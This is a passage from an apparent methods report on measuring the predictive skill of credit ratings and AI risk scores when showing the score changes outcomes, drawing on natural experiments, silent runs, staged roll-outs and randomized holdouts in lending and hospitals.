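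The remedy works only if an early alert has the same effect as a late one. Otherwise the result mixes the benefit of an alert with the benefit of getting it sooner. The first score must also affect the outcome only through alerts. The remedy also gives less precise estimates. In Hait's simulations, the first-score estimates varied about twice as much as the highest-score estimates. This would be a serious problem in a study like Gallo and colleagues', where the interval was already wide.

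Analysts who have only the highest scores may still be able to bound the error. Hait proves that when alerts can move later scores in only one direction, the error equals the relative jump in density at the cut-off multiplied by a difference in untreated risk. That difference is between the patients whom the alert added to or removed from the group just above the cut-off and the patients just below it. If the relative jump is 20% and the risks differ by at most 10 percentage points, the error is at most 2 percentage points.

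Hait did not reanalyse the Epic study, where the bias could make the benefit look smaller or larger than it is. In the first version above, the bias hides a benefit. But if an alert slightly raises everyone's later scores, the same model makes a 4-point reduction look like 4.4 points.

### Effects away from the cut-off

A regression discontinuity compares people who are all subject to the same rule, so it misses any effect the rule has on both sides of the cut-off. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be, using data from a scholarship experiment in Malawi. In 2015 the experimenters randomly assigned students to a control group or to a programme that offered about 10 dollars, a substantial sum there, for reaching the top 15% in an exam. Imai and colleagues analysed the older students' test scores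 from the following year.

Within the programme, students just above the line later did better than those just below it, which suggests that the money helped. Imai and colleagues then compared the students just below the line with control students of the same rank, who had no award to aim for. The students in the programme did worse, and the gap was more than twice the apparent benefit of the money. Students who thought the top 15% was out of reach may have stopped trying. In the original experiment, all but the strongest students reported less motivation to study.

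The combined effect at the cut-off was negative, although its interval included zero. The comparison also assumes that the offer did not change how the students ranked in the exam. With a weaker assumption, Imai and colleagues could only give a range for the discouraging effect, but every value in it was at least as bad as the original estimate.

Borrowers who know that a lender requires a score of 620 might respond in similar ways. Someone at 610 may pay off debts to reach it, while someone at 520 may give up. Both responses depend on how far the person is from the cut-off, so they would distort the within-band test. In Malawi, the discouraging effect was about twice as large at the 80th percentile as at the 40th, although students at both levels were below the cut-off and received no award. The test is more reliable when the people being scored do not know their scores or the cut-off.

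## When ratings were withheld, deleted or changed without news

A cut-off provides evidence only about cases near it. Governments, index providers and rating agencies have occasionally changed ratings, or who could see them, for thousands of borrowers at once and for reasons unrelated to the borrowers' risk. Researchers have used these natural experiments to study a wider range of cases.

Suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies and keeps the ratings secret for a year. The ratings can't have caused any of that year's defaults, so if the low-rated companies default more often, the agency knew something about their risk. The default rate at each grade is the withheld rate $m_0$ that a skill score requires.

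Suppose an agency lowers 100 public ratings because it has rewritten its rulebook. If those companies then default more often than similar companies whose ratings stayed the same, the lower ratings are probably responsible. Like the jump at a cut-off, the difference in default rates measures the effect of one rating relative to another and is not evidence of skill.

Most studies of such events use a method called *difference-in-differences*. The analyst measures how much the outcome changed in the group the event affected and subtracts the change in a comparison group:

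$$\text{effect} = \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{affected, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{affected, before}}\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, before}}\big).$$

The two groups may start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if they would have changed by the same amount without the event. Analysts usually check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more credible but not proven.

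### Argentina opens its credit registry

Argentina's central bank set up a credit registry in 1991. Every month, banks report each borrower's debt, collateral and rating, which ranges from 1 (safest) to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 mostly follow automatically from missed payments, but banks use their own judgement to choose between 1 and 2. From 1995, the central bank shared a borrower's ratings with other lenders only if the borrower had owed more than 200,000 dollars in total at some point in the past year, or if some bank had rated the borrower 3 or worse in the past two years. This restriction kept down the cost of distributing the data on magnetic tape.

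CD-ROMs made the limit unnecessary, and in April 1998 the central bank announced that it would share the records of almost all borrowers, going back to January. This revealed the ratings of about 540,000 firms and individuals, which previously only the central bank and the bank that wrote them could see.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Public Information and Coordination*, studied 1,006 borrowers that owed between $175,000 and $225,000 before the announcement. They compared the newly exposed borrowers, those below the limit, with borrowers above it, whose records other lenders could already see. The table shows how the first group changed relative to the second.

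| Outcome | All exposed borrowers | Exposed borrowers with a rating of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly default rate, first month | +2.2 points | +13.1 points |
| Cumulative defaults | +3.7 points after three months | +25 points after six months |
| Total debt | Down 8–12% within a year | Down 19–25% within five months |

The increase in defaults came entirely from borrowers that at least one bank had rated 2. Defaults rose in May, before most other lenders had seen these ratings, so their reactions to the bad news probably don't explain the increase. The first disc came out in late May with only about a quarter of January's entries, and the records for the first three months of the year were not complete until October.

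Hertzberg and colleagues attribute the early defaults to what each bank expected the others to do. A firm that borrows from two banks may fail if either refuses to renew its loan, so each bank has less reason to renew if it expects the other to pull out. A bank that had privately rated a firm 2 now knew that the other bank would see the rating, which gave it a reason to pull out first even though it had learned nothing new about the firm. Banks that had rated a firm 2 cut their lending to it by 30–40% within five months, even when the firm's other lenders had rated it 1. Firms with a single lender had no such decline.

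A rating of 2 was therefore partly self-fulfilling once other lenders were going to see it. In the notation used earlier, $d$ was large for firms rated 2 and close to zero for firms rated 1. A default table compiled from the months after April 1998 would include that difference and so overstate the ratings' skill. However, the central bank had released a stock of old bad news all at once, and the rise in the default rate was short-lived. Routine disclosure, in which lenders learn of each bad rating as it is written, could have a much smaller effect.

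The main threat to the study is that firms above the limit differed from those below it. Firms above it borrowed from fewer banks, possibly because their records were already public, so they may have been less exposed to any other shock that made lenders nervous in 1998. Hertzberg and colleagues allowed for each firm's trend in debt and repeated the debt analysis with a false date one year later and a false limit of 300,000 dollars, finding no effect in either case. Most of the borrowers had clean records, so the 13-point estimate depends on a minority of a small sample.

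The registry could also support a test of skill, although the study does not report one. An analyst could check the ratings that banks gave small borrowers before April 1998 against defaults before the announcement. The available records start in January 1998, so the test would cover only about three months of outcomes. The bank that wrote a rating could also act on it, so the test would show how well a rating predicts default when only its author knows it.

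### When people know that disclosure is coming

The Argentine defaults began before most lenders could see the new ratings. An analyst who dated disclosure from October, when the records were complete, would have counted the defaults between May and October as happening while the ratings were withheld. The ratings would then have seemed to predict a wave of defaults that their own coming release had helped to cause, an effect economists call *anticipation*. To avoid this error, the analyst has to end the withheld period when people learn that disclosure is coming.

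Banks can also change their ratings in anticipation of sharing them. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2016), in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, used the same reform to study what banks did between the announcement in April and the start of sharing, which they date to July. They compared borrowers who owed $150,000–200,000 with those who owed $200,000–250,000, and found that banks raised some ratings and lowered others.

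Banks downgraded some of their best customers. A bank that knows a borrower is safe, while its competitors don't, can charge more than the risk justifies. If the bank honestly rated that borrower 1, competitors could see the rating and make a better offer. The downgrades came from local banks, which tend to know their customers best, and were more common where a bank was the borrower's only lender or faced more competition. They also seem to have kept competitors from lending to these borrowers. After the reform, borrowers with one lender and the best rating found it easier to get loans elsewhere, but those whose bank had strategically downgraded them did not.

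Banks also upgraded weak borrowers who had several lenders. This fits Hertzberg and colleagues' account, since a bank that fears lenders will rush to withdraw credit has a reason to hide bad news that might prompt them to do so. Together the changes made the ratings less informative. Before the reform, borrowers with the safest ratings were less likely to default, but afterwards that pattern weakened or reversed.

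The registry's ratings from before April 1998 were therefore different forecasts from its later ones, although the same banks produced them on the same scale. Hertzberg and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using ratings from before the announcement to sort firms. A test of the hidden ratings would overstate the skill of the published ones.

The people who build an AI model and enter its data may have a financial interest in its forecasts, even though the model itself has none. A vendor might move an alert threshold before launch to avoid embarrassing misses, and a loan officer who knows that head office will see a score might enter a more generous figure for an applicant's income. After such changes, a silent test of the earlier version is weak evidence about the live one. The organisation can reduce the problem by freezing the model and its settings before the test begins, and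 by checking whether the inputs shift after the announcement.

People may also work differently when they expect a score. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomized trial at a bank that was introducing credit scores for small businesses. Loan committee members worked harder and handled more cases when they knew that a score would become available. An organisation that measures its usual practice just before introducing scores may therefore record unusually careful work.

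A company can ask several agencies for a rating and hide all but the one it likes. *What Happens When Ratings Shopping is Visible* examines 57,478 ratings of 12,094 Indian firms around January 2017, when stricter disclosure rules revealed the ratings that companies had refused to accept. Investors had not seen these ratings, which is useful for a test of skill, but companies are most likely to refuse low ratings, particularly if another agency has offered a better one. Refused ratings are therefore a poor sample of an agency's work, as AI scores that staff had chosen to switch off would be of an AI system's.

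### Chile deletes default records

In February 2012 a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the past defaults of anyone who had owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about 5,000 dollars) in missed payments in December 2011. The law covered 21% of Chilean adults. Lenders who checked bureau records could no longer tell these people from people who had never defaulted. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through a separate system, but not unpaid bills at department stores or utilities.

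Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, studied how the deletion affected everyone, including people with clean records. They trained one model to predict bank defaults from borrowing data and bureau records, and another from borrowing data alone. The difference between a person's two predictions shows how much riskier or safer that person would look to a lender after the deletion.

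About 53% of borrowers would look at least 15% riskier, 16% would look at least 15% safer, and the remaining 32%, whom Liberman and colleagues used for comparison, would look much the same. New borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Because the riskier-looking group was larger, total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about 40 million dollars in six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from a base of 26%, while rates on large loans did not change.

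The result depends on the deletion not affecting the comparison group's borrowing. To test this, Liberman and colleagues compared people in that group whose missed payments were just below the 2.5 million peso limit for deletion with those just above it. They found no difference in borrowing.

The study shows that withholding information about some people can affect many others. The deletion hurt people with clean records because lenders could no longer tell them apart from recent defaulters. This is interference, and an AI developer could also cause it by hiding the scores for only some cases. The study measures borrowing, so it does not show whether deleting a person's record makes that person more or less likely to default.

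Chile's deleted records could also support a test of skill, because researchers still had them after lenders lost access. Among people whom lenders could not tell apart after February 2012, an analyst could check whether those with a deleted default defaulted more often on new loans. The check would have to exclude people with bank defaults, which banks could still see, and people whose old lenders still knew about their defaults.

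The prediction models used by Liberman and colleagues are weaker evidence of how much the records helped prediction. Adding the records improved the out-of-sample log likelihood, a measure of fit where values closer to zero are better, from −0.305 to −0.295. But most of the outcomes behind those figures came from before the deletion, when lenders could see the records and respond to them. Some of that small improvement could therefore have come from lenders' responses changing the outcomes.

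### Better information can change who gets a loan

*Information and default in consumer credit markets* (2014) examines the opposite change, in which an online loan market unexpectedly began showing lenders more of each applicant's credit information. Default fell by 17 percentage points among high-risk borrowers and hardly changed among low-risk borrowers. Lenders' returns rose by about 12 points at first, but the gain faded over five weeks.

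The evidence in the study suggests that the 17-point fall came from lenders becoming better at picking the safer applicants, rather than from disclosure helping people to repay. New lenders who were good at this also joined the market. The quality of applicants did not change, even on characteristics that lenders couldn't see in either period.

An invented example shows how selection alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose half of the high-risk applicants have a 50% chance of default and the other half have a 16% chance. Lenders who can't tell them apart fund equal numbers of each, and 33% of the loans default. With more information, they fund only the safer half, and the default rate falls by 17 points to 16%, though no applicant's own risk has changed.

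The disclosure effect $d$ does not include changes in which loans lenders make. The fall in defaults is still some evidence of skill, because lenders could not have used the new information to choose safer borrowers unless it distinguished them from riskier ones. But the fall reflects both the credit information and how lenders used it, so it does not show how accurate any particular score was.

The main weakness of a before-and-after comparison in one market is that it could pick up some other change in the economy or the website at the same time. Low-risk borrowers saw almost no effect, which makes this less likely, though a general improvement might also have helped risky borrowers most.

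### Ratings that changed while borrowers did not

John Moody published the first letter ratings of corporate bonds in a book in April 1909. It covered railroads, which then dominated the American bond market. No regulation or loan contract mentioned ratings, so a low one could affect a railroad only by changing what investors thought or did. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that the ratings could largely be reproduced from figures already on sale in investor manuals.

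Investors still reacted to the ratings. Bernstein and colleagues compared bonds whose ratings were worse than their market prices implied to other bonds with the same rating. A bond's *yield* is the return investors earn by buying it at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. Yields on the bonds with disappointing ratings rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points relative to the others, or about 3–5% of the average yield. The effect was weaker for railroads with prominent bankers on their boards, presumably because investors already trusted them.

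One threat to this finding is that unusually low yields may drift back up without any rating. Prices of seldom-traded bonds are noisy, so some bonds would by chance have looked safer in early 1909 than they were. Bernstein and colleagues also compared bonds that started with similar yields, only some of which received disappointing ratings, and found a similar result. They found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before April.

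In 1982 Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones, for all bonds at once and without warning. An A bond, for example, became A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that when the finer rating was better than expected, the company's debt gained value and its shares lost value, while its total value did not change. Option prices implied that investors expected the company's share price to fluctuate less.

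The losses to shareholders make sense if the rating changed investors' beliefs about risk. Risk favours a company's owners at its creditors' expense, as in Boot and Milbourn's model, so if investors decide that a company is safer than they thought, its debt becomes more valuable and its shareholders have less chance of a very large gain. If the better rating had also saved the company from a costly bankruptcy, as in Manso's model, its total value should have risen. Kliger and Sarig's result is therefore some evidence against a large effect on default, although it reflects only what investors expected, and small effects would be hard to detect in share prices.

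The same refinement did affect companies' behaviour. Tang reported in 2009 that companies whose finer grade was better than average then borrowed more cheaply, issued more debt and invested more than companies whose finer grade was worse. More debt can raise the risk of default while cheaper debt lowers it, so these results do not establish whether defaults rose or fell.

Nothing had happened to the companies when Moody's refined its ratings, but investors did learn more about what Moody's thought of them. Bernstein and colleagues add that rules based on ratings existed by 1982, so a bond that moved closer to the investment-grade line may have gained value because investors expected more funds to be allowed to hold it. Researchers cannot use the refinement to separate this effect from a change in beliefs about risk.

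### A change in the rulebook

The investment bank Lehman Brothers published widely used indices of American corporate bonds. It counted a bond as investment grade only if both Moody's and S&P did. In January 2005 it announced that from July it would include Fitch and use the middle of the three ratings. Lehman would then reclassify a bond with BB+ from Moody's and BBB− from both S&P and Fitch from junk to investment grade. All three ratings were already public, and official regulations did not change.

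Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2012), in *Bond Ratings Matter*, followed 57 bonds that moved up under the new rule. The bonds earned about 1.3% more than expected around the announcement and 3.1% more by July, and the gain remained at the end of the year. Trading in them doubled, and insurance companies bought more of them.

Bonds with a favourable Fitch rating gained mainly just below the investment-grade line, where a better index rating mattered most, and the companies' share prices did not react. If investors had decided that Fitch was a better judge of risk than they had thought, these bonds should have gained at every level of the scale. Bonds too small for the index also gained, which counts against forced buying by funds that track the index as the explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the label itself attracted buyers. The main weakness in their evidence is that few bonds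 were upgraded, though other bonds that were now closer to an upgrade also gained.

A higher bond price can help a company survive by lowering the interest rate when it next borrows. The company still owes the same interest on the bonds it has already sold. If a bond's price changes by about 5% for every percentage point of yield, a gain of 3.1% means the yield has fallen by about 0.6 points. A company that borrowed 100 million dollars at the lower rate would save about 600,000 dollars a year. That might prevent a default at a struggling company, but it would make no difference to a healthy one.

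The studies of 1909, 1982 and 2005 are therefore good evidence that ratings affect prices, but much weaker evidence that they affect defaults. The Argentine study measures default, but its most striking figures come from firms that depended on several nervous lenders.

### Can a credit score cause default?

Purnanandam and Wirth studied an online lending marketplace in *Can Credit Rating Affect Credit Risk?* (2023). According to their abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate even if underlying record*, a regulatory change in March 2020 gave borrowers with similar risk different FICO scores. They estimate that a score one standard deviation higher cut the default rate over the following year by 76%.

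An effect this large would give a lender an impressive default table even if the score had no predictive skill. Three groups of equally risky borrowers might happen to have scores one standard deviation apart. If the 76% reduction applied at each step and the lowest-scoring group defaulted at a rate of 20%, the next would default at 4.8% and the highest at about 1.2%.

The estimate depends on the rule having changed borrowers' scores without otherwise helping them to repay. The abstract does not name the rule, but the best-known candidate from that month, an American pandemic relief law called the CARES Act, would not meet this condition without further adjustment. According to CFPB (2022), a report by the US consumer finance regulator, the law suspended payments on federal student loans, cut their interest rate to zero and marked overdue loans as up to date unless the borrower was already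 in default. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that this last step raised the median score of the affected borrowers by 74 points.

Borrowers whose scores rose would also have had more cash each month, which could reduce defaults even if no lender saw the new score. Their other debts may have changed too, since *Debt Moratoria*, a study of the payment pause, finds that borrowers took on more private debt while their student loans were on hold.

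A better comparison would use two groups whose payments the law suspended, only one of which had overdue loans to correct. Both would get the pause, and the group with overdue loans would also get the jump in scores. But people with overdue loans were already in more trouble. The pause might have helped them more, by removing a bill they could not afford, or less, because they had stopped paying that bill anyway. An analyst could compare the groups' defaults on loans that lenders had priced before March 2020. A new score could not change the interest rate on those loans, so a difference in those defaults would point to the relief.

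Until such checks are available, the 76% is best treated as a sign that credit scores could have a large effect on default, but a poor estimate of the effect's size.

### Running an AI system silently

A computer can score every case and store the results at almost no cost, so an AI developer can withhold scores on purpose, an opportunity that rating agencies rarely had. In a *silent run*, the system scores live cases for some weeks or months while nobody who could act on the scores can see them. The outcomes are therefore withheld outcomes, and the analyst can calculate the AUC, calibration and skill score directly from them. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the Epic sepsis model this way, as described earlier.

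The scores have to stay hidden from everyone who can influence the outcome, including a project nurse who can see the test screen and might phone the ward about a worrying patient. The organisation also needs to save each score when the system produces it. Scores calculated months later from the archive may use laboratory results that arrived late or entries that staff later corrected, and so look more accurate than scores produced at the time.

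During a silent run, staff have to work as they usually do, but Paravisini and Schoar's trial suggests that they may not if they know a score is coming. If the hospital already uses an older score, the silent run measures how well the new one predicts outcomes while staff are using the older one. That helps in deciding whether to switch, but it doesn't show how well the new score would predict outcomes if staff had no score, because the older score may already have led them to prevent some outcomes.

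A silent run becomes less informative over time because patients, treatments and record-keeping change after the launch. Repeating the silent run would help, but it would mean taking the tool away from staff who may have come to rely on it.

### Staged roll-outs

Large organisations rarely switch on a new system at every site at once, and the sites still waiting for it can generate hidden scores. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, introduced an alert for patient deterioration in stages at 19 hospitals in northern California. Escobar and colleagues reported the results in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020).

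The comparison patients were in hospitals that had not yet switched on the alert, but their condition would have triggered it. This avoids comparing patients who triggered alerts with healthier patients who did not. The analysis covered 15,487 hospital stays with live alerts and 28,462 comparison stays. After adjustment for differences between the patients, those with live alerts were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (95% interval 10% to 22%).

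This estimates the disclosure effect for patients above the alert line, including the effect of the nurses who reviewed and followed up the alerts. To measure skill, an analyst would also need the scores and outcomes of patients at the waiting hospitals who stayed below the line, since an AUC depends on how the model ranks patients on both sides of it.

Time is the main difficulty with a staged roll-out. Hospitals wait first and go live later, so the comparison stays tend to be older. If care was improving everywhere for other reasons, the alert would get credit for the improvement. Difference-in-differences can correct for this when some hospitals are still waiting. An invented example uses patients to whom a model gives a 30% risk at two hospitals:

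| Hospital | Bad outcomes before July | Bad outcomes after July |
|---|---|---|
| A, which switches on alerts in July | 30% | 24% |
| B, which is still waiting | 34% | 32% |

The rate fell by 6 points at hospital A and by 2 points at hospital B, so the alerts lowered hospital A's rate by an estimated 4 points. Without them, its rate after July would have been about 28%. The model's forecast of 30% was therefore 2 points too high for that period, although it looks 6 points too high when compared with hospital A's own log. Repeating the calculation at other scores would give $m_0$ across the whole range.

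The correction assumes that the two hospitals would have improved equally. It fails if managers choose to start with the hospitals improving fastest, or with those where a recent scandal has already led to other reforms. Randomizing the order would remove this problem. Evaluators should also compare each new site with sites still waiting for the alert, because results at earlier sites may still be changing as staff learn to use it.

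The system must also not affect hospitals that are still waiting for it. Doctors who also work at a hospital that already has it may bring new habits with them, and training sessions before the launch may change care before any alert appears. Argentina's borrowers illustrate the second problem, which the analyst can reduce by leaving out the weeks between the first training session and the launch. Hait showed that an early alert can change a patient's later scores, so it is also safer to compare patients when they first cross the alert line.

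### Outages

An accidental outage also creates a short period of hidden scores if the model keeps running while the display is broken, or if an engineer can reconstruct the missing scores exactly from stored data. Nobody has time to anticipate the outage or adjust the ratings beforehand.

The cause of the outage must be unrelated to the cases. A server that fails under heavy load tends to fail when the hospital is crowded, and patients may do worse on those days whatever their scores. The outage must also affect only the score. If the whole records system fails, staff lose laboratory results and prescriptions too, and patients get worse care than under usual practice.

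Staff may also remember scores they saw before the outage. The cleanest evidence comes from cases that begin and reach their main decision during the outage, but there may not be many of them. A hospital that admits 60 patients a day will admit about 15 during a six-hour outage, and most of them will still be there when the scores come back. An outage is therefore more useful for studying outcomes that follow within hours than for studying survival at six months.

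A lender with 1,000 applications a day would collect cases faster, but during an outage its officers might put difficult applications aside until the system returned. The loans they approved in the meantime would then be the easy ones. The analyst should check whether the number and type of decisions changed, and pool data from several outages only if staff responded to each in the same way.

### New versions

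Switching to a new version of an AI system is the closest AI equivalent to Lehman's new rulebook. At the switch, some cases would move from a low-risk label to a high-risk label even though nothing about them had changed. If the developer runs both versions on every case before and after the switch, and shows staff only the current version's label, the analyst can estimate both the effect of the label and whether the new version's labels contain predictive information that the old version's lacked.

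Suppose a lender finds the following default rates:

| Label from old version | Label from new version | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 8% | 9% |
| Low | High | 12% | 15% |

Before the switch, loan officers saw the same low-risk label for both groups. The new version's labels were hidden, so they cannot have caused the 4-point gap between 8% and 12%. The new version had identified a real difference in risk. After the switch, default rose by 1 point among borrowers whose label stayed the same and by 3 points among those whose label changed. The high-risk label therefore seems to have added about 2 points to the second group's default rate.

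A lender that looked only at its records after the switch would see a 6-point gap and might attribute all of it to the new version's skill. The 4-point gap is a fairer measure, but it measures only what the new version adds to the old one. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, it reflects learning in the world the old model helped to shape.

As in the within-band test, officers must see only the label. Both versions must also be fixed before the comparison, because retraining the new one on outcomes that arrive during the test may give it information about the borrowers used to evaluate it.

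Officers may also trust the system more, or less, because they know it is new. If they start charging every borrower with a low-risk label a lower rate, the switch will also affect the group whose label stayed the same, and subtracting that group's change will give the wrong answer. The lender can look for this by checking whether interest rates changed in that group.

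## Randomly choosing who sees the forecast

Laws, outages and new versions can change who sees a score, but they may change other things too. The American pandemic relief law raised some borrowers' credit scores but also suspended their loan payments. Choosing at random who sees the scores avoids this problem. A hospital can score every patient on arrival, save the scores and use a random-number generator to choose whose scores the staff will see. The patients whose scores stay hidden form the holdout.

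### What each group measures

Let $Z$ equal 1 for patients whose scores the staff see and 0 for patients in the holdout. Chance alone determines $Z$, so patients with the same score are equally risky on average in both groups. The withheld rate and the disclosure effect are therefore

$$m_0(s) = E[Y \mid S = s, Z = 0],$$

$$d(s) = E[Y \mid S = s, Z = 1] - E[Y \mid S = s, Z = 0].$$

The holdout gives $m_0$ at every score, so an analyst can calculate the AUC, calibration and skill score directly from the holdout data. The disclosure effect at each score is the rate among patients whose forecasts were disclosed minus the rate in the holdout.

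Such a trial would have shown that the lender's random scores had no predictive skill. If the lender had hidden the scores of half its 1,000 borrowers, about 20% of that half would have defaulted, whichever score they had. A trial would also have shown that the hospital's scores were predictive, even though its extra care prevented readmissions. Among patients whose scores were hidden, about 25 of the 250 scored at 10% and 75 of the 250 scored at 30% would have been readmitted, compared with 25 of 250 at each score among patients whose scores were disclosed.

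The estimate of the disclosure effect is less precise than the estimate of the withheld rate because it combines the chance errors of two groups. With these numbers, the 95% interval for the withheld rate at the higher score is about 24% to 36%, and the interval for the disclosure effect is about −27 to −13 points.

A silent run also measures outcomes when forecasts are withheld, but comparing them with outcomes when forecasts are disclosed has to wait until after the launch. In a randomized trial, both groups are in the hospital during the same months, so a new drug or a bad flu season affects them equally.

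Even with randomization, a visible alarm can prompt extra tests that help define the outcome, as lactate tests do for BEACON. The alarm can also change a patient's later scores, so the analyst should use each patient's score from before randomization.

### Randomizing the viewer, the score or the action

Instead of randomly choosing which staff see the real score, an organisation can randomize which score people see, as in Gower-Winter and Krempl's test. Every case then has a displayed score, so the test does not provide $m_0$.

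An organisation can still learn something about skill from a test with random numbers if it keeps the real scores on file. Suppose loan officers see only a random number. They cannot react to the real score, so if default rates rise with the real score among borrowers who drew the same number, the real score contains information about default. But few lenders or hospitals could justify asking staff to act on numbers they know are meaningless, so this design suits low-stakes settings better.

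The remaining option is to randomize the action. A hospital could draw lots for extra care among patients with the same score. Suppose 10% of those who get the care are readmitted, compared with 30% of those who don't. The difference measures the benefit of the care, regardless of who would normally receive it. To get $m_0$, the hospital also needs to know what staff would do without the score. If they would give the care to a quarter of these patients, chosen without regard to anything else that affects readmission, the readmission rate with the score withheld would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%. Staff rarely choose patients that way, so hiding the score is a more reliable way to estimate $m_0$.

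### Who borrows and how they repay

A high interest rate can raise a lender's default rate in two ways. It may put off safe customers, who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, and it may make the loan harder to repay for those who accept. Only the second is a disclosure effect on a given borrower. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the two effects by randomizing the advertised rate and the final rate independently.

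They worked with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year, and mailed offers to about 58,000 former clients. They randomized the advertised rate within each client's risk category, from 3.25% a month up to the client's usual rate. About 5,000 people applied, and loan officers approved 4,348 of them without knowing the experimental rates. The software revealed the final rate only after approval, and for 41% of clients it was lower than the advertised one. The lender also told a randomly chosen 47% that they would keep their low rate on future loans for a year if they repaid on time.

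Invented default rates show how this separates the two effects:

| Advertised rate | Final rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 20% |
| High | Low | 17% |
| Low | Low | 14% |

The borrowers in the top two rows accepted the same offer, so the 3-point gap between them is the effect of price on repayment. The borrowers in the bottom two rows paid the same price, so the gap between them reflects who accepted each offer. Without the surprise discount, the lender would see only the full 6-point gap.

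In the real data, the final rate had a small and uncertain effect on repayment. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the share of months in which a borrower was behind on payments by about 3%, and even this was only marginally significant. The promise of cheap future loans had a larger effect, lowering different measures of default by 13–21%. Higher advertised rates were associated with slightly worse repayment in every analysis, but the association was never statistically significant.

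These estimates are relevant to this report's first example, in which a bank's high interest rate may have caused the default the bank predicted. The South African lender normally charged its safest clients 7.75% a month and its riskiest 11.75%. If each percentage point of interest has the same effect, the extra 4 points would raise the share of loans that end up in collection by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 12%. The 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to +4.3 points. At this lender, then, charging riskier clients more could not have created a very large gap in default between risk categories.

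That is hard to reconcile with Purnanandam and Wirth's estimate that a better credit score cut default by 76%. But a FICO score affects a person's access to credit everywhere, not only the price of one loan. Karlan and Zinman's borrowers also had good repayment records, and most took four-month loans, whereas a higher rate may do more damage over the life of a mortgage.

A lender could use the same two stages to test an AI score. It would first randomly decide whether to advertise a rate based on the score or the standard rate. After applicants accept a higher, score-based rate, it would give a random share of them the standard rate instead. The default rate with the score withheld comes from the borrowers whose advertised and final rates were both set without the score.

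The surprise must be a discount, since raising the price after someone has accepted would be unfair and often illegal. The design can therefore measure how a higher price affects people willing to accept it, but not how it would have affected those who went elsewhere. Hospitals face a similar split when patients can decline a programme. The score affects who is invited, the invitation affects who enrols, and the care affects their outcomes.

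### Telling the borrower and telling the lender

The strong response to future interest rates suggests that what borrowers expect can matter more than what they currently pay. Some experiments have therefore changed what borrowers know but not what lenders know.

Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied 406,994 clients of Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company. From June 2015, all of them could look up their FICO scores on its website. The company sent quarterly emails about the scores to a randomly chosen group of about 90% of the clients, and the rest, the control group, did not get these emails. In the first year, 32% of the emailed group looked at their scores, 8 percentage points more than in the control group. After a year, the share of clients with a payment at least 30 days late was 0.7 percentage points lower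 in the emailed group than in the control group, or 4% lower in relative terms.

If the emails worked only by getting people to look at their scores, the whole effect came from the 8% who would not have looked otherwise. Dividing 0.7 by 0.08 gives a reduction of about 9 points for those people, which matches Homonoff and colleagues' estimate. The emails might also have reminded people to pay, and if so, 9 points is too high. As evidence against this, clients whose emails stopped after three quarters were doing just as well a year later as those who still received them. A later survey found that fewer people in the emailed group overestimated their scores, which suggests that some had learned they were riskier than they thought.

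Lenders could see everyone's FICO score throughout the Sallie Mae experiment, so the scores were not fully withheld even for the control group. An analyst could still use the control group to measure how well FICO scores predict late payment when borrowers get no special notice of them. This would require each person's score from the start of the experiment, because the emails slightly raised later scores.

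In China, a lender warned randomly chosen borrowers that it would report their repayment to a public credit registry. Some received the warning before taking the loan and others afterwards. *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?* (Liao, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the warnings cut default by 3.7 to 7 percentage points and raised the share of people who took the loan by 4.1 points.

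Like Karlan and Zinman's surprise discount, the timing of the warning helps separate changes in who borrows from changes in how they repay, because only a warning sent before the loan can affect who borrows. Default fell by a similar amount whether the warning came before or after the loan, so Liao and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people repaid much more than they changed who borrowed. Nobody in this experiment learned a score, but borrowers still changed their behavior because future lenders would see their record.

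The Guatemalan lender Génesis informed its staff and its borrowers about a credit bureau at different times. J-PAL's *Providing Credit Information to Borrowers to Improve Repayment in Guatemala* summarizes the research by de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet. Between 2001 and 2003, Génesis introduced the bureau in stages across 39 branches without telling its borrowers, and a 2003 survey confirmed that they knew nothing about it. In 2004 the researchers taught about 5,000 people from randomly chosen borrowing groups in seven branches how the bureau worked and how repaying one lender could affect credit from others.

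While only the lender knew about the bureau, the main change was in who got loans. After a branch started using the bureau, the shares of individual clients joining and leaving each rose by about 14 percentage points, and groups became more likely to expel members. Among borrowers, J-PAL reports a 6-point fall in late payments, and groups that received the training took 27% more loans from other lenders than groups without it. The randomized evidence is stronger than the staged evidence because Génesis chose the order in which its branches started using the bureau.

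A score has a separate disclosure effect for each audience, so a report of a trial needs to state from whom the score was withheld. Suppose a bank shows a score to its loan officers and also to applicants through an app. Comparing a group in which both see the score with a group in which neither does gives the combined effect. To separate the two effects, the bank also needs a group in which only the officer sees the score and another in which only the applicant does. The score's measured skill also depends on which group's outcomes are used to evaluate it.

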